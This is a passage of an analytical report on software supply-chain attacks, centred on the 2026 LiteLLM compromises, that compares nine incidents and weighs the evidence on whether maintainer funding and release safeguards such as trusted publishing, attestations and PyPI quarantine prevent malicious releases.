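The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) has the most precise timeline. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 27 minutes later. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after it was uploaded.

The report arrived just after five in the morning in California, but LiteLLM's team did not learn of the problem until shortly before six. The attack had also reached the official container images, which had been safe in March. The images remained available until 14:20, partly because the company had to wake the people who had access to them.

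*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads, or around 470 a minute, compared with about 780 a minute in March by PyPI's count. The rate may have been lower because more users had pinned an exact version after the first attack, though the two counts may have used different methods.

Within about four and a half hours of the release, the thieves were trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking, in which criminals run models at a victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but nobody has publicly identified the October attacker.

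### The incidents compared

The table compares these cases with the attacks on XZ Utils, chalk and axios. A dash marks a point that the accounts above do not settle.

| Incident | Money behind the project | Who was in charge | Safeguard that failed | Who noticed | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, Dec 2022 | Meta, then the Linux Foundation | Large team | Library's name left free on PyPI | – | 5 days |
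| XZ Utils, Feb 2024 | None, a hobby project | Two maintainers, one of them the attacker | Trust in a new co-maintainer | Andres Freund of Microsoft | 33 days to the first warning |
| Ultralytics, Dec 2024 | Company | Company staff | Workflow that trusted strangers' submissions | Users | About 12 hours for the first version |
| chalk and debug, Sept 2025 | Volunteers | Several people, any one of whom could publish | Login that a fake email could defeat | Other developers | About 2 hours |
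| Trivy, March 2026 | Aqua Security | Company staff | Stolen credentials only partly replaced | Socket | About 5½ hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | BerriAI | Company staff | Publishing token within a scanner's reach | Callum McMahon of FutureSearch | 2 h 32 min |
| axios, March 2026 | – | One person with full control, plus collaborators | Direct uploads still allowed | Users, then a collaborator | 2 h 54 min |
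| Mistral and TanStack, May 2026 | Mistral is a company | – | – | Aikido | – |
| LiteLLM, Oct 2026 | BerriAI, with a director of security | An owner and at least two engineers | Exposed key never revoked, approval rule relaxed | Lidor Machluf of Upwind | 1 h 44 min |

Six of the nine incidents involved a project backed by a company or a large foundation, and one of those projects belonged to a security company. Only XZ Utils and the chalk group clearly depended on volunteers. Lack of money is therefore not the common factor, at least in the simple sense of a project with no income.

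Attackers' use of other people's valid credentials comes closer to being a common factor. It played a part in the compromises of Ultralytics, chalk, Trivy and axios, and in both compromises of LiteLLM. PyTorch and XZ are exceptions, since nobody stole anything from PyTorch's team and Jia Tan's rights at XZ were properly granted.

Some of the nine incidents are also linked. The March attack on LiteLLM grew out of the one on Trivy, and SOCRadar attributes the May wave to the same group. Amazon attributes the chalk and axios attacks to a single attacker. If both are right, there may have been only six separate attackers, and their habits will have shaped the pattern as much as any weakness in the projects.

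### Whether a company can be short of security staff

Supporters of paying maintainers can reply that a company may have money and still employ too few people to look after security. LiteLLM is some good evidence for this. In March, when its package was being installed 15 to 20 million times a week, the company was only beginning to advertise for a security engineer. In October, nobody saw an early-morning alarm for most of an hour. The master key stayed valid for months although the team knew it had to be revoked, which suggests that no one was responsible for checking that the list was finished. Since underfunding depends on how widely people use a project, a start-up whose product is on so many machines might well count as underfunded.

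The reply has limits, because most of the failures at these companies would have taken little work to avoid. Registering a name, revoking a key or pinning a scanner's version takes a few minutes if somebody remembers to do it, and LiteLLM had a director of security when the October attack happened. Treating every lapse as proof that a team was too small would mean that no incident could count against the theory. A proper test would compare the number of security staff at compromised companies with the number at similar companies that escaped, but companies seldom publish those figures.

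Commercial success can create pressure to release quickly. BerriAI relaxed LiteLLM's approval rule to speed up releases, and a hobbyist with no customers has less reason to hurry. This is only one case, and with more engineers BerriAI might have kept the rule and still released as quickly. But a grant that paid only for faster releases could easily have made security worse.

### Why famous incidents are a poor sample

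None of this means that volunteers' packages are safer. The incidents in the table became famous because the packages were popular, and popular AI packages tend to have companies behind them. Comparing the risks would also require knowing how many packages of each kind attackers could have chosen. Suppose there were 1,000 equally popular packages, and companies ran 100 of them and volunteers ran 900. Six incidents among the companies' packages and two among the volunteers' would be rates of 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent. If companies ran 900 and volunteers ran 100, the same incidents would be rates of 0.7 per cent and 2 per cent, and the volunteers' packages would look about three times as dangerous.

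The incidents do support a narrower conclusion, that money doesn't always keep attackers out. One well-funded victim is enough to show this, even if the sample is biased.

The sample probably also leaves out the attacks that were hardest to detect. Security firms watch the best-known packages most closely, and there may be nobody comparing a small, single-maintainer library's releases with its source code. McMahon found the March malware because it crashed a laptop. If the same attackers had put malware that worked properly into an obscure package, the attack might have gone undetected and been missing from the table.

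## Whether funding has improved maintainers' security

The attacks on company-backed projects show that funding doesn't guarantee security, but it may still help. Researchers and funders have tested this by comparing paid with unpaid maintainers, funded with unfunded packages, and the same project before and after a grant. They have fairly good evidence that funding leads maintainers to do more work, but much less evidence that this work makes anyone safer.

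### What paid maintainers report

Tidelift collects money from businesses and pays the maintainers of packages those businesses use. According to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, Tidelift's 2024 survey found that paid maintainers were 55 per cent more likely than unpaid ones to adopt important security and maintenance practices. Sixty per cent of all respondents were unpaid hobbyists.

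Paid maintainers were slightly more likely than unpaid ones to use two-step logins (76 against 68 per cent). The gap was wider for signed releases (50 against 28 per cent) and widest for having several people review code (53 against 27 per cent). Of the three, code review would help most against a malicious release, but pay may not be the reason for the gap. About a quarter of the respondents maintained packages as part of a salaried job, and an employee is more likely than a hobbyist to have colleagues who can review code.

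Tidelift also has an interest in the result, and the maintainers reported their own habits. Companies may prefer to pay people who already work carefully. Pressures other than pay also change habits. Maintainers said they spent 11 per cent of their time on security, up from 4 per cent in 2021, although the proportion of unpaid hobbyists was the same in 2024 as in 2023.

Sixteen per cent of all respondents were hobbyists who said they would rather stay unpaid, so even a very generous fund would miss more than a quarter of the unpaid group.

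### Where the figure of 264 days comes from

Supporters of putting projects under a foundation often cite a claim that such projects fix security problems 264 days faster. The figure comes from the *10th Annual State of the Software Supply Chain*, which the security company Sonatype prepared with help from Tidelift and others. Sonatype compared packages backed by foundations such as Apache and Eclipse with packages without that backing. It also reported that packages with paid maintainers fixed outstanding vulnerabilities "up to 45% faster" and had half as many.

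Foundation projects in the comparison had 162 per cent more GitHub stars than the others, and Sonatype found separately that flaws in popular packages get fixed sooner. Sonatype describes no adjustment for this, so some of the 264 days may be due to popularity. Foundations can also choose which projects to take in.

The 264-day figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sonatype's results. Popular packages fixed flaws 32 per cent faster, which Sonatype equates to about 50 days. That implies that less popular packages took roughly 156 to 206 days, depending on how one reads "32 per cent faster", and no project could fix flaws 264 days sooner than that. The two comparisons must have used different samples or definitions. Foundation projects probably do fix flaws sooner, but the size of the advantage is unknown.

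### Security scores of funded and unfunded packages

Sara Ann Brackett, John Speed Meyers and Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked whether general funding, with no particular security work attached, goes with better security. For DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), they took the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm and searched for signs of money from six sources. They then compared the packages' Scorecard ratings, the automated marks out of ten that Wellnhofer objected to. These are some of the averages that DFRLab published:

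| Source of money | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub sponsors of individual contributors | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub sponsors of the whole organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective, a fundraising site | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

The researchers' short answer to whether more money leads to better security was "kind of". On PyPI, every type of funding in the table was associated with a higher security score. On npm, only organisational sponsorship and Open Collective funding were, and funded packages as a whole scored no better than unfunded ones.

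Even the PyPI result depends on a minority of packages. The 214 with a single source of money averaged 5.25, only 0.08 above the unfunded ones, and it was the 81 with two or more sources that pulled the average up. A package that attracts several funders is probably well known and well organised already, which might explain its score better than the money does. (The npm figures deserve less trust, because the study gives the average for unfunded packages as 4.3 in one place and 4.21 in another.)

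Funded PyPI packages did better on active maintenance and fixing known vulnerabilities, but no better on reviewing code before accepting it. Packages whose main contributors had individual sponsors did slightly worse on review, perhaps because these sponsorships tend to go to people who work alone. The experts who advised Ladisa and colleagues had rated code review as the most useful safeguard.

A Scorecard rating can also rise without much change in security. On npm, Tidelift's packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones for having a security policy. Tidelift's terms require such a policy, and a file with the right name is enough to pass the check. Sonatype looked for a link between Scorecard ratings and lingering vulnerabilities, but its results were inconclusive.

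A comparison at a single point in time can't show whether the funding or the good practice came first. Tidelift gathered some evidence on this by paying the maintainers of 26 projects to improve parts of their Scorecard ratings and following the projects for 20 months. Their ratings rose steadily, while those of a loosely described comparison group stayed level or fell. Hanford (2023) reported these results on Tidelift's behalf in *New data showing the impact of paying maintainers*.

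A higher score was the expected result of paying people to raise it. DFRLab also reports that 55 per cent of the group were neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to do so. Much of the gain could therefore disappear if the payments stop.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

The record for OpenSSL is much longer. A few weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) to support neglected projects. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reports that the CII started with almost $4 million from 19 companies. The CII paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, but eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reports that its organisers declined to disclose how much each project received.

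Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, compared OpenSSL before and after the Heartbleed vulnerability. By the end of 2016, the number of code changes per month had tripled, the team had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and the code had become simpler. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the sixteen or so years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The count was lower when the project was most neglected, so it is a poor measure of OpenSSL's security.

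The improvement also took time. Large changes to OpenSSL's code began only in February 2015, ten months after Heartbleed, because the team first had to recruit people, agree on policies and plan the work. A funder who checked after six months might have concluded that the grant had failed.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the CII. Donations paid for two more developers, and Rich Salz of the internet company Akamai joined the team and helped modernise its methods. Google and the OpenBSD project each started a rival version of the library, and many security researchers began looking for flaws in the original. Walden's method extends the trend from before a chosen date and measures how far later results depart from it, so it can't separate the effects of changes that happened at about the same time.

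The CII was less successful with the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks in agreement. It funded both the project and a hostile breakaway version. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, this did little to relieve the shortage of money and staff and left two rival projects where there had been one. The CII renewed neither grant for 2017. OpenSSL's developers, by contrast, felt they had stopped "firefighting" and could work on new features.

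The CII paid OpenSSL's two developers for three years, and the project is in better financial shape now than when that funding ended. According to OpenSSL (2023), support contracts have been its main source of income since 2020. In 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, enough to pay eight people full-time, and was interviewing for three or four more posts. Sponsorship was too small and unpredictable to fund any hires.

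OpenSSL could make that change because it could sell things companies needed, such as fixes for old versions and help with a US government standard for cryptography. Seventy firms seem unlikely to buy support contracts for tqdm's progress bars, so a smaller library might be as short of money after the same three-year grant as it was before.

### Twelve funded repositories and their unfunded peers

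The German government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, in 2022 to pay for specific maintenance work. Its contracts start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) compared 12 repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects (PyPI, the Ruby registry RubyGems, the data-transfer tool curl and the programming language Fortran) with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar levels of use.

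Funded projects may already have been growing faster than unfunded ones, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Domenech Burin therefore identified the rises and falls that the unfunded repositories shared, measured how closely each funded repository had followed them before its contract, and projected what it would have done without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between that projection and what actually happened. Since the model uses logarithms, an estimate of *d* means a change of (e^*d* − 1) × 100 per cent. For code changes, *d* was 0.89, a rise of 144 per cent.

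The table lists all seven results. The last three percentages are calculated from Domenech Burin's estimates. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the funding had no effect.

| Measure | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Proposed changes accepted | +175% | 0.04 |
| Code changes | +144% | 0.006 |
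| New proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Issues closed | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The first four results are statistically significant (p < 0.05). They show that people contracted to write code wrote more of it, which is reassuring but unsurprising. The jump in new issues could mean that users had become more engaged, that the new code had more bugs, or that people were submitting AI-written reports.

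The number of contributors barely changed. The extra work seems to have come from existing contributors, so the money did more to relieve underfunding than to address the shortage of maintainers. Domenech Burin writes that money alone may not overcome the shortage of maintainer capacity, but also points out that the agency has a separate fellowship for developers. This fund may therefore never have been meant to attract new people.

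Domenech Burin reports no significant effect on closed issues or releases, but there may still have been one. The best estimate is that funded projects closed more than twice as many issues, though the data is too noisy to rule out chance. Releases may have fallen by about half. If so, the most likely harmless explanation is that developers were doing larger jobs and published bigger versions less often. Fewer releases would still matter to users, who get most fixes only when a new version comes out.

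This is the best design anyone has yet applied to the question, but none of its seven measures is of security, and the sample is small. The 12 repositories belong to four projects, so one busy project could shift the averages a lot. The contracts also paid for different work, with curl's covering 122 known bugs and PyPI's mainly new features. Each estimate averages every quarter since the contract began, so it doesn't show whether activity dropped when the money stopped. Domenech Burin works for the agency, though the mixed results don't seem promotional.

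A little evidence from elsewhere suggests what happens after public money ends. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) cites a programme for software prototypes in which roughly 60 per cent of projects continued development afterwards, but over half had trouble finding money to grow.

### What GitHub's fund counts

GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, started its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024. Each project gets $10,000, with $6,000 paid during three weeks of security training and $2,000 at each of two checks, after six and twelve months. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*, published in February 2026, describes the third group, which cost $670,000 and included 67 projects, among them Python, PyPI and the data library pandas. GitHub reported that 99 per cent of these projects, presumably all but one, finished with GitHub's main security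 features switched on.

Enabling a security feature is an activity rather than a security outcome, and the features are GitHub's own. Many are free for public projects, so the funding mostly paid for maintainers' attention. That may be sensible, because a volunteer who has meant to turn on a scanner for two years will probably do it in a week set aside for the purpose.

Some of GitHub's other counts are closer to real results. Maintainers of the 138 projects in its first three groups dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords and publishing tokens. Credentials like these played a part in most of the nine incidents compared earlier. Even if the training achieved nothing else, its $1.38 million cost comes to about $2,300 per leak. However, GitHub doesn't say how many of the secrets still worked or gave access to anything important.

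*Securing the supply chain at scale* also reports that the first 71 projects fixed over 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by GitHub's own code scanner. Scanners raise false alarms and flag trivial problems, so the figure isn't comparable with the 91 flaws in OpenSSL. GitHub's report also had no comparison group, and the projects would no doubt have fixed some of the flaws anyway.

The fourth group, described in GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* (2026), is closer to the software in this report's first example. Its 50 projects included Starlette, FastAPI and the image library Pillow, all of which vLLM needs, as well as LangChain, which developers use to build AI applications. Pillow's maintainers ended up with an incident response plan and a written analysis of likely threats. Such a plan could save hours during an attack, but its value is hard to know before one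 happens.

The payments at six and twelve months give maintainers a reason not to drop their new security habits as soon as the training ends. GitHub hasn't said in either of its 2026 reports how many projects passed the checks at those points. That number would be more informative than the 99 per cent figure because it would show whether the habits lasted.

### What Alpha-Omega's larger grants bought

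Alpha-Omega, a fund associated with OpenSSF, makes fewer and larger grants than GitHub. OpenSSF reports that the fund put $5.8 million into 14 projects in 2025 and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements. If all the money went to those 14 projects, they received an average of about $414,000 each, or 41 times what GitHub gives. The Linux Foundation says the fund has made more than 70 grants since 2022, totaling over $20 million. Several AI companies contributed to a further $12.5 million in March 2026.

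Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the fund's combination of grants and committed recipients as "a formula that worked". The fund, which was financed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, was judging its own results.

One Alpha-Omega grant can be traced to a repair. It paid for the audit of vLLM that found the flaw in Starlette, a package the grant wasn't meant for. But no grant to either project could have made users install the fix sooner.

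Alpha-Omega (2024) also says that its effects are lasting, because the organisations it had supported were starting to follow its grants with their own budgets and fundraising for security staff. That would be better than a permanent subsidy. It seems most likely at large foundations, which can raise money, whereas a sole maintainer with no organisation has no budget to take over the cost.

### Which forms of payment do what

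These programmes paid for quite different things. The table gives a rough judgement of each form of payment, based on the results so far and the incidents.

| Form of payment | What it seems best for | What is left when the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| Salary for a developer | Steady repair work, and a second reviewer if the post goes to someone new | Past fixes, but little capacity unless other income appears |
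| Contract for set work | Large jobs, such as rebuilding a release pipeline | The finished work |
| Audit | Accidental flaws in existing code | The fixes, though later code goes unaudited |
| Training with a small grant | Leaked keys and risky settings | The settings, and perhaps the habits |
| Donations | Costs such as hosting | Depends on how the maintainer spent them |
| Bug bounty | Finding flaws in well-staffed projects | The fixes |
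| Security post at a registry | Rules that protect every package | The rules, but not the emergency cover |

Small donations have the least evidence behind them. Tsakpinis and colleagues cite research in which donations did not consistently lead to more development. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) cites another study that found more activity among sponsored developers, but they may have attracted sponsors because they were already active. Sponsors often give as little as $5 a month. Twenty sponsors at that rate would provide $100 a month, which might buy an hour or two of an experienced programmer's time.

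Audits are easier to assess because they produce a list of flaws. OSTIF says that over ten years its reviews took more than 13,000 hours and found over 800 vulnerabilities, 121 of them critical or high in severity. That is about 16 hours per vulnerability and 107 per serious one. However, an audit doesn't cover later versions, whether legitimate or malicious.

If projects lack people to fix flaws, bug bounties pay the wrong people, because they reward reporting. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) found that rewards for supplying a fix averaged $4.95 for flaws with an official public identifier and $9.18 for the rest. Many reports carried no reward for a fix. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* advises projects to have basic security practices in place before offering a bounty, since a bounty can overwhelm a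 project with too few maintainers. The curl project has ended its bounty even though it is well run.

A salary can do the most for a project with few maintainers, but only if it pays for an additional person. The same $150,000 could let a sole maintainer give up a day job or pay a second programmer for a year, and most of the studies don't record which way the money was used.

### Paying for security staff at a registry

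Alpha-Omega also pays for security engineers at organisations that many projects rely on, among them Mike Fiedler at PyPI. Zhou, in *Open Source Security*, recounts that PyPI had offered two-step login since 2019, but adoption stalled because nobody had the time to push it through. Fiedler introduced the requirement in phases and ran a large campaign to explain it. Every package on PyPI now comes from an account with two-step login. (Zhou manages open-source funding at Amazon, which helps to pay for Alpha-Omega.)

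PyPI's volunteers might eventually have made the same change without the grant. Still, few other grants have changed practice at every project they were meant to reach, including those whose maintainers never applied for anything. Domenech Burin estimates that PyPI hosts about 794,000 projects. If a security engineer cost $250,000 a year, an illustrative figure, that would be about 31 cents per project a year.

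Two-step login has limits, as the March attack on LiteLLM and the fake email to Junon showed.

Registry staff also respond to emergencies. PyPI took 73 minutes from the first report to block the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, and 77 minutes in October. At the download rates on those days, an extra hour meant tens of thousands more downloads. Funders could measure response time, and cutting it from 75 minutes to 15 would probably protect more people than most individual grants. But that would require someone to be on call at night, which a single engineer can't do alone.

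### Faster fixes and fewer compromises

Of this evidence, only Sonatype's compares how quickly funded and unfunded projects fix their flaws, and it doesn't control for the projects' popularity. Even if funding reliably sped up fixes, only some of the benefit would reach users. Sonatype also found that 95 per cent of the vulnerable versions people downloaded already had a fixed replacement, so a quicker fix from the maintainer would have made no difference to those downloads.

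No one has shown that funding leads to fewer compromises, and a programme of the present size probably couldn't. Suppose 1 package in 1,000 suffers a malicious release each year and funding halves that rate. A standard formula gives the number of package-years that the funded and unfunded groups would each need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

7.84 × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

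The 188 projects in GitHub's four groups would take about 250 years to provide that much data, or 25 years if popular packages are ten times as likely to be attacked. These rates are invented, but at any plausible rate, a year or two without a reported compromise among a funder's projects is almost no evidence that the funding improved their security.

Researchers could instead measure things that happen more often and bear directly on the known attacks, such as how long a project takes to fix a reported flaw, whether a leaked key still works a week later, and how many people can publish a release. DFRLab suggests a randomised trial, which would address the concern that funders pick the best-run projects. A fund that can't support every good applicant could choose among them by lot, then track both those it funded and those it didn't.

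Domenech Burin suggested a cheaper approach, comparing funded projects with those that the Sovereign Tech Agency had shortlisted but could not afford to fund. The agency already had a list of the unfunded projects, but those projects had never agreed to the use of their data for research. Funders could ask for that permission on future application forms.

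## Whether release checks and verification have stopped compromises

Malicious releases are still too rare to measure whether funding prevents them. Release checks are easier to judge because each is meant to block a particular route of attack, so one can ask whether it would have stopped a known attack. LiteLLM is the most useful case because attackers published malicious versions both before and after its developers tightened their release process.

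After the March attack, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, LiteLLM moved its release process into a separate code repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its container images. It still had these safeguards in October, when its own pipeline published the malicious version 1.107.0. Each safeguard answers only a narrow question:

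| Safeguard | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step login | The person logging in has a password and a second proof, such as a code or a hardware key | Whether a fake site has captured both, or a thief holds a token issued after login |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the pipeline that the project named | Who started the pipeline, and what it built |
| Provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and pipeline produced a file | Where the file came from | Whether the code is safe |
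| Reproducible build, which anyone can repeat from the source to get an identical file | The file matches the source | Whether the source is safe |
| OpenSSF Scorecard rating | The project appears to follow recommended practices | Anything invisible from outside, such as a leaked key |
| Registry quarantine, which blocks downloads of a suspect package | Somebody has raised a credible alarm | Every installation before the block |
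| Update delay | The version has been public for a set time | Whether anyone examined it during that time |

### Two-step login

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required a second login step from everyone who publishes there, so a stolen or guessed password is useless by itself. The rule applies to both hobbyist libraries and PyTorch.

Attackers in the best-known cases got around two-factor authentication. Josh Junon gave a login code to a fake site. The thieves who took LiteLLM's publishing token in March did not need to log in. In October the attacker held tokens that GitHub had issued to LiteLLM's staff and treated as having already passed the second factor. Wang adds that such tokens are also exempt from the repeat login GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes. The attacker could therefore switch off the release repository's protections without authenticating again.

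PyPI recommends hardware keys, which resist fake login pages. A hardware key would probably have protected Junon, but it would not have helped LiteLLM in either month. PyPI's incident report doesn't include the number of hijacked accounts before and after the 2024 rule, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown. Some attackers invent whole companies to trick a maintainer, presumably because passwords alone don't get them far.

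### What trusted publishing closes

With trusted publishing, the pipeline requests a new credential from the registry each time it publishes. The registry checks that the request comes from the pipeline the project registered, then issues a credential that soon expires. PyPI points out that a thief would have to use this credential almost immediately, but could use an ordinary token long after stealing it, even if the project never noticed the theft.

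Publishing without a stored PyPI token would probably have prevented the March attack on LiteLLM as it happened, because the compromised scanner would have found no token for the attackers to upload their own files with. But the scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step, which would have been risky even with nothing stored there. Dholakia and Jaff planned to separate the pipeline into four isolated parts, for two kinds of tests, security scans and publishing. That separation may have mattered as much as the change of credentials. A project also has to delete its old tokens, as Ultralytics discovered.

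Trusted publishing also benefits other projects. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, and the thieves use them to put the same malware into more packages. A developer whose project uses trusted publishing has no PyPI token to steal, but attackers can still steal the developer's GitHub credentials. The October attacker used GitHub tokens to point the trusted pipeline at a different copy of the code, without stealing a PyPI credential. PyPI accepted the resulting package because it came from the right pipeline.

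In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack, Mozilla.ai stated that with its set-up a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package". LiteLLM's October release shows that this claim does not hold in general. Mozilla.ai may have stricter rules on who can change its pipeline, but in that case those rules provide the protection. LiteLLM had such rules too, and the attacker overrode them with the organisation owner's token.

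Both LiteLLM and telnyx, the other package hijacked in March, adopted trusted publishing after the attacks. PyPI does not say in its report how many projects use it, and popular packages can still publish without it, as vLLM did for the release described at the start. Even a complete count would not show whether trusted publishing reduces compromises. For that, someone would have to track how attackers get in over several years. If fewer compromises begin with stolen tokens and the total falls, trusted publishing is probably working, but if attacks on pipelines rise enough to offset the drop, attackers have only changed methods. Valsorda's 18 cases are too few to show a trend either way.

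The registry's own system can also have flaws. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes Bloom Security's research on npm's version of trusted publishing. A flaw left more than 1,500 packages open to malicious releases by outsiders, even without stolen credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after receiving the report.

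The affected packages had been downloaded more than 10 million times in all, an average of about 6,700 each. Most were therefore probably obscure, though a few popular ones could account for much of the total. Their maintainers had followed the recommended practice and could not have repaired the flaw themselves. A shared system has the advantage that one repair can protect everyone, but those maintainers had to wait four months for it. (Adebayo's article is a contributed piece built on research by a company that sells security.)

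### What the October attestation could show

LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, writes that the signature and stated origin looked correct for that reason. Neither was forged. They show which pipeline released a package, but an attacker can release malicious code through that pipeline too.

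How much the attestation could have revealed depends on what it recorded. LiteLLM's release repository does not contain LiteLLM's own code, which it fetches from elsewhere. The attacker made it fetch from a repository with a nearly identical name. If the attestation named only the release repository and its pipeline, it would have looked normal. If it also named the repository that supplied the code, the altered name would have been visible but easy to miss. Wang's account of the attack does not include the contents of the attestation.

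Even a visible clue helps only if something checks it, and a person glancing at a page of technical details would probably not notice one extra character. An installer would need to have the correct repository for LiteLLM's code set in advance and refuse any file that listed a different one.

A missing attestation can be more informative than a valid one. PyPI notes that attestations let users detect a release that did not come through a project's usual process. The axios attackers bypassed the project's signed pipeline by uploading their files directly, so an installer that required the usual attestation would have rejected both malicious versions, though it would have accepted LiteLLM 1.107.0.

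Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. This is sensible, but it would not have changed the outcome in October, because a pipeline that someone has pointed at the wrong code will sign that code either way.

### Comparing the package with the public code

Comparing the published source archive with LiteLLM's public code could have exposed the October release without anyone analysing the malware. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, made this comparison file by file and found that the archive did not match the code labelled as version 1.107.0. It most closely matched a later state of the public code, with five files altered. The installable packages also contained additional files that were not in that later state.

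Four of the five alterations were harmless, and LiteLLM's previous legitimate release had the same four. A strict automatic comparison would therefore have flagged both version 1.107.0 and the safe version before it. A team that had seen the same warning several times might well have learned to ignore it. The routine extra scripts in XZ Utils' releases caused the same problem.

Reproducible builds are meant to remove harmless differences between builds, so that every honest build gives an identical file and any difference is worth investigating. Achieving this takes patience, because the time, the name of the machine or the exact version of a tool can change the result. Compiled packages are especially difficult, and LiteLLM now publishes seven files for each version to suit different systems.

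Checking releases against the public code would have applied to six of the nine incidents compared earlier, more than any other check on the list except the update delay. The harmful code, or the part that activated it, was absent from the public source for XZ, Ultralytics and the October LiteLLM release. The same was probably true of chalk, axios and the March LiteLLM release, since the attackers used stolen credentials to publish directly.

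But somebody has to make the comparison before people install the file. Singh's analysis helped explain the attack on the day it happened, but PyPI had already removed the release by then. A registry could run the comparison on every upload, although it would need to know how to build each project. The rebuild must also start from the right files. Rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have produced a perfect match, because the archive contained the script that activated the backdoor.

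No measurement of the method's effect is available for Python packages. The method also does not detect a harmful change that a trusted maintainer makes in public, so somebody still has to read the code to find one.

### Whether a security score predicts trouble

OpenSSF's Scorecard checks for several of the weaknesses that attackers have exploited, including workflows that run untrusted submissions and tools that are not pinned to a fixed version. Such a check can easily catch a problem like LiteLLM's unpinned scanner, which gave attackers access in March.

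The rating is based on the public repository, where most of the causes of the October attack weren't visible. It can't show that somebody forgot to revoke a key, or that an experimental tool held a token with far more rights than it needed. LiteLLM could therefore have had an excellent score on the morning of 21 October.

Sonatype tried to link Scorecard ratings to lingering vulnerabilities, but the results were inconclusive. This is unsurprising because the number of recorded flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. An audited library that scores 9 out of 10 may have more recorded flaws than an unaudited one that scores 3.

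A fairer test would check whether low scores predict malicious releases in the following year, but such releases are so rare that the study would need tens of thousands of packages, as would a study of funding. For now, a score is most useful as a to-do list for a maintainer with time to act on it, and is a poor reason for a user to trust a package.

### How quickly PyPI blocks a malicious release

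Quarantine is the only one of these safeguards with good timings. PyPI added a malware-reporting button in 2024 and received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March. PyPI also needs automatic blocks like the one that stopped telnyx, because people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

| Malicious release | Upload to first report | First report to block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 79 minutes | 72 minutes | 152 minutes |
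| telnyx, March | 105 minutes | 117 minutes | 222 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October | 27 minutes | 77 minutes | 104 minutes |

LiteLLM's exposure was shorter in October than in March entirely because the first report came sooner. After the report, PyPI took about as long to block the release as it had in March. (PyPI's two figures for LiteLLM in March add up to a minute less than its total, presumably because of rounding.) If PyPI had blocked the October release ten minutes after the report, it would have been available for 37 minutes instead of 104. At a steady rate, that would have cut the 49,000 downloads counted by Wiz to about 17,000. PyTorchKR points out that automated copies inflate such totals, so downloads overstate the number of infected machines in either case.

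Requiring fewer reports before an automatic block would be an easy way to respond faster, but a few mistaken or malicious reporters could then halt a package that thousands of companies need. For a new version of a heavily used package, a temporary block on weak evidence still seems better than waiting, because a block is easier to reverse than stolen credentials are to replace.

Reporting malware has also become easier. Willison (2026) writes that Claude helped Callum McMahon confirm the March malware and suggested the address of PyPI's security team. Without that address, a user with no contacts at the registry could have lost time looking for the right person.

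A PyPI quarantine does not block container images hosted elsewhere. PyTorchKR reports that GitHub's container registry still offered the malicious October images until 13:51 UTC, and that Docker Hub kept offering them for almost an hour after PyPI blocked the package. Anyone who started LiteLLM from its newest image in that hour got the malware.

### What a seven-day delay would have avoided

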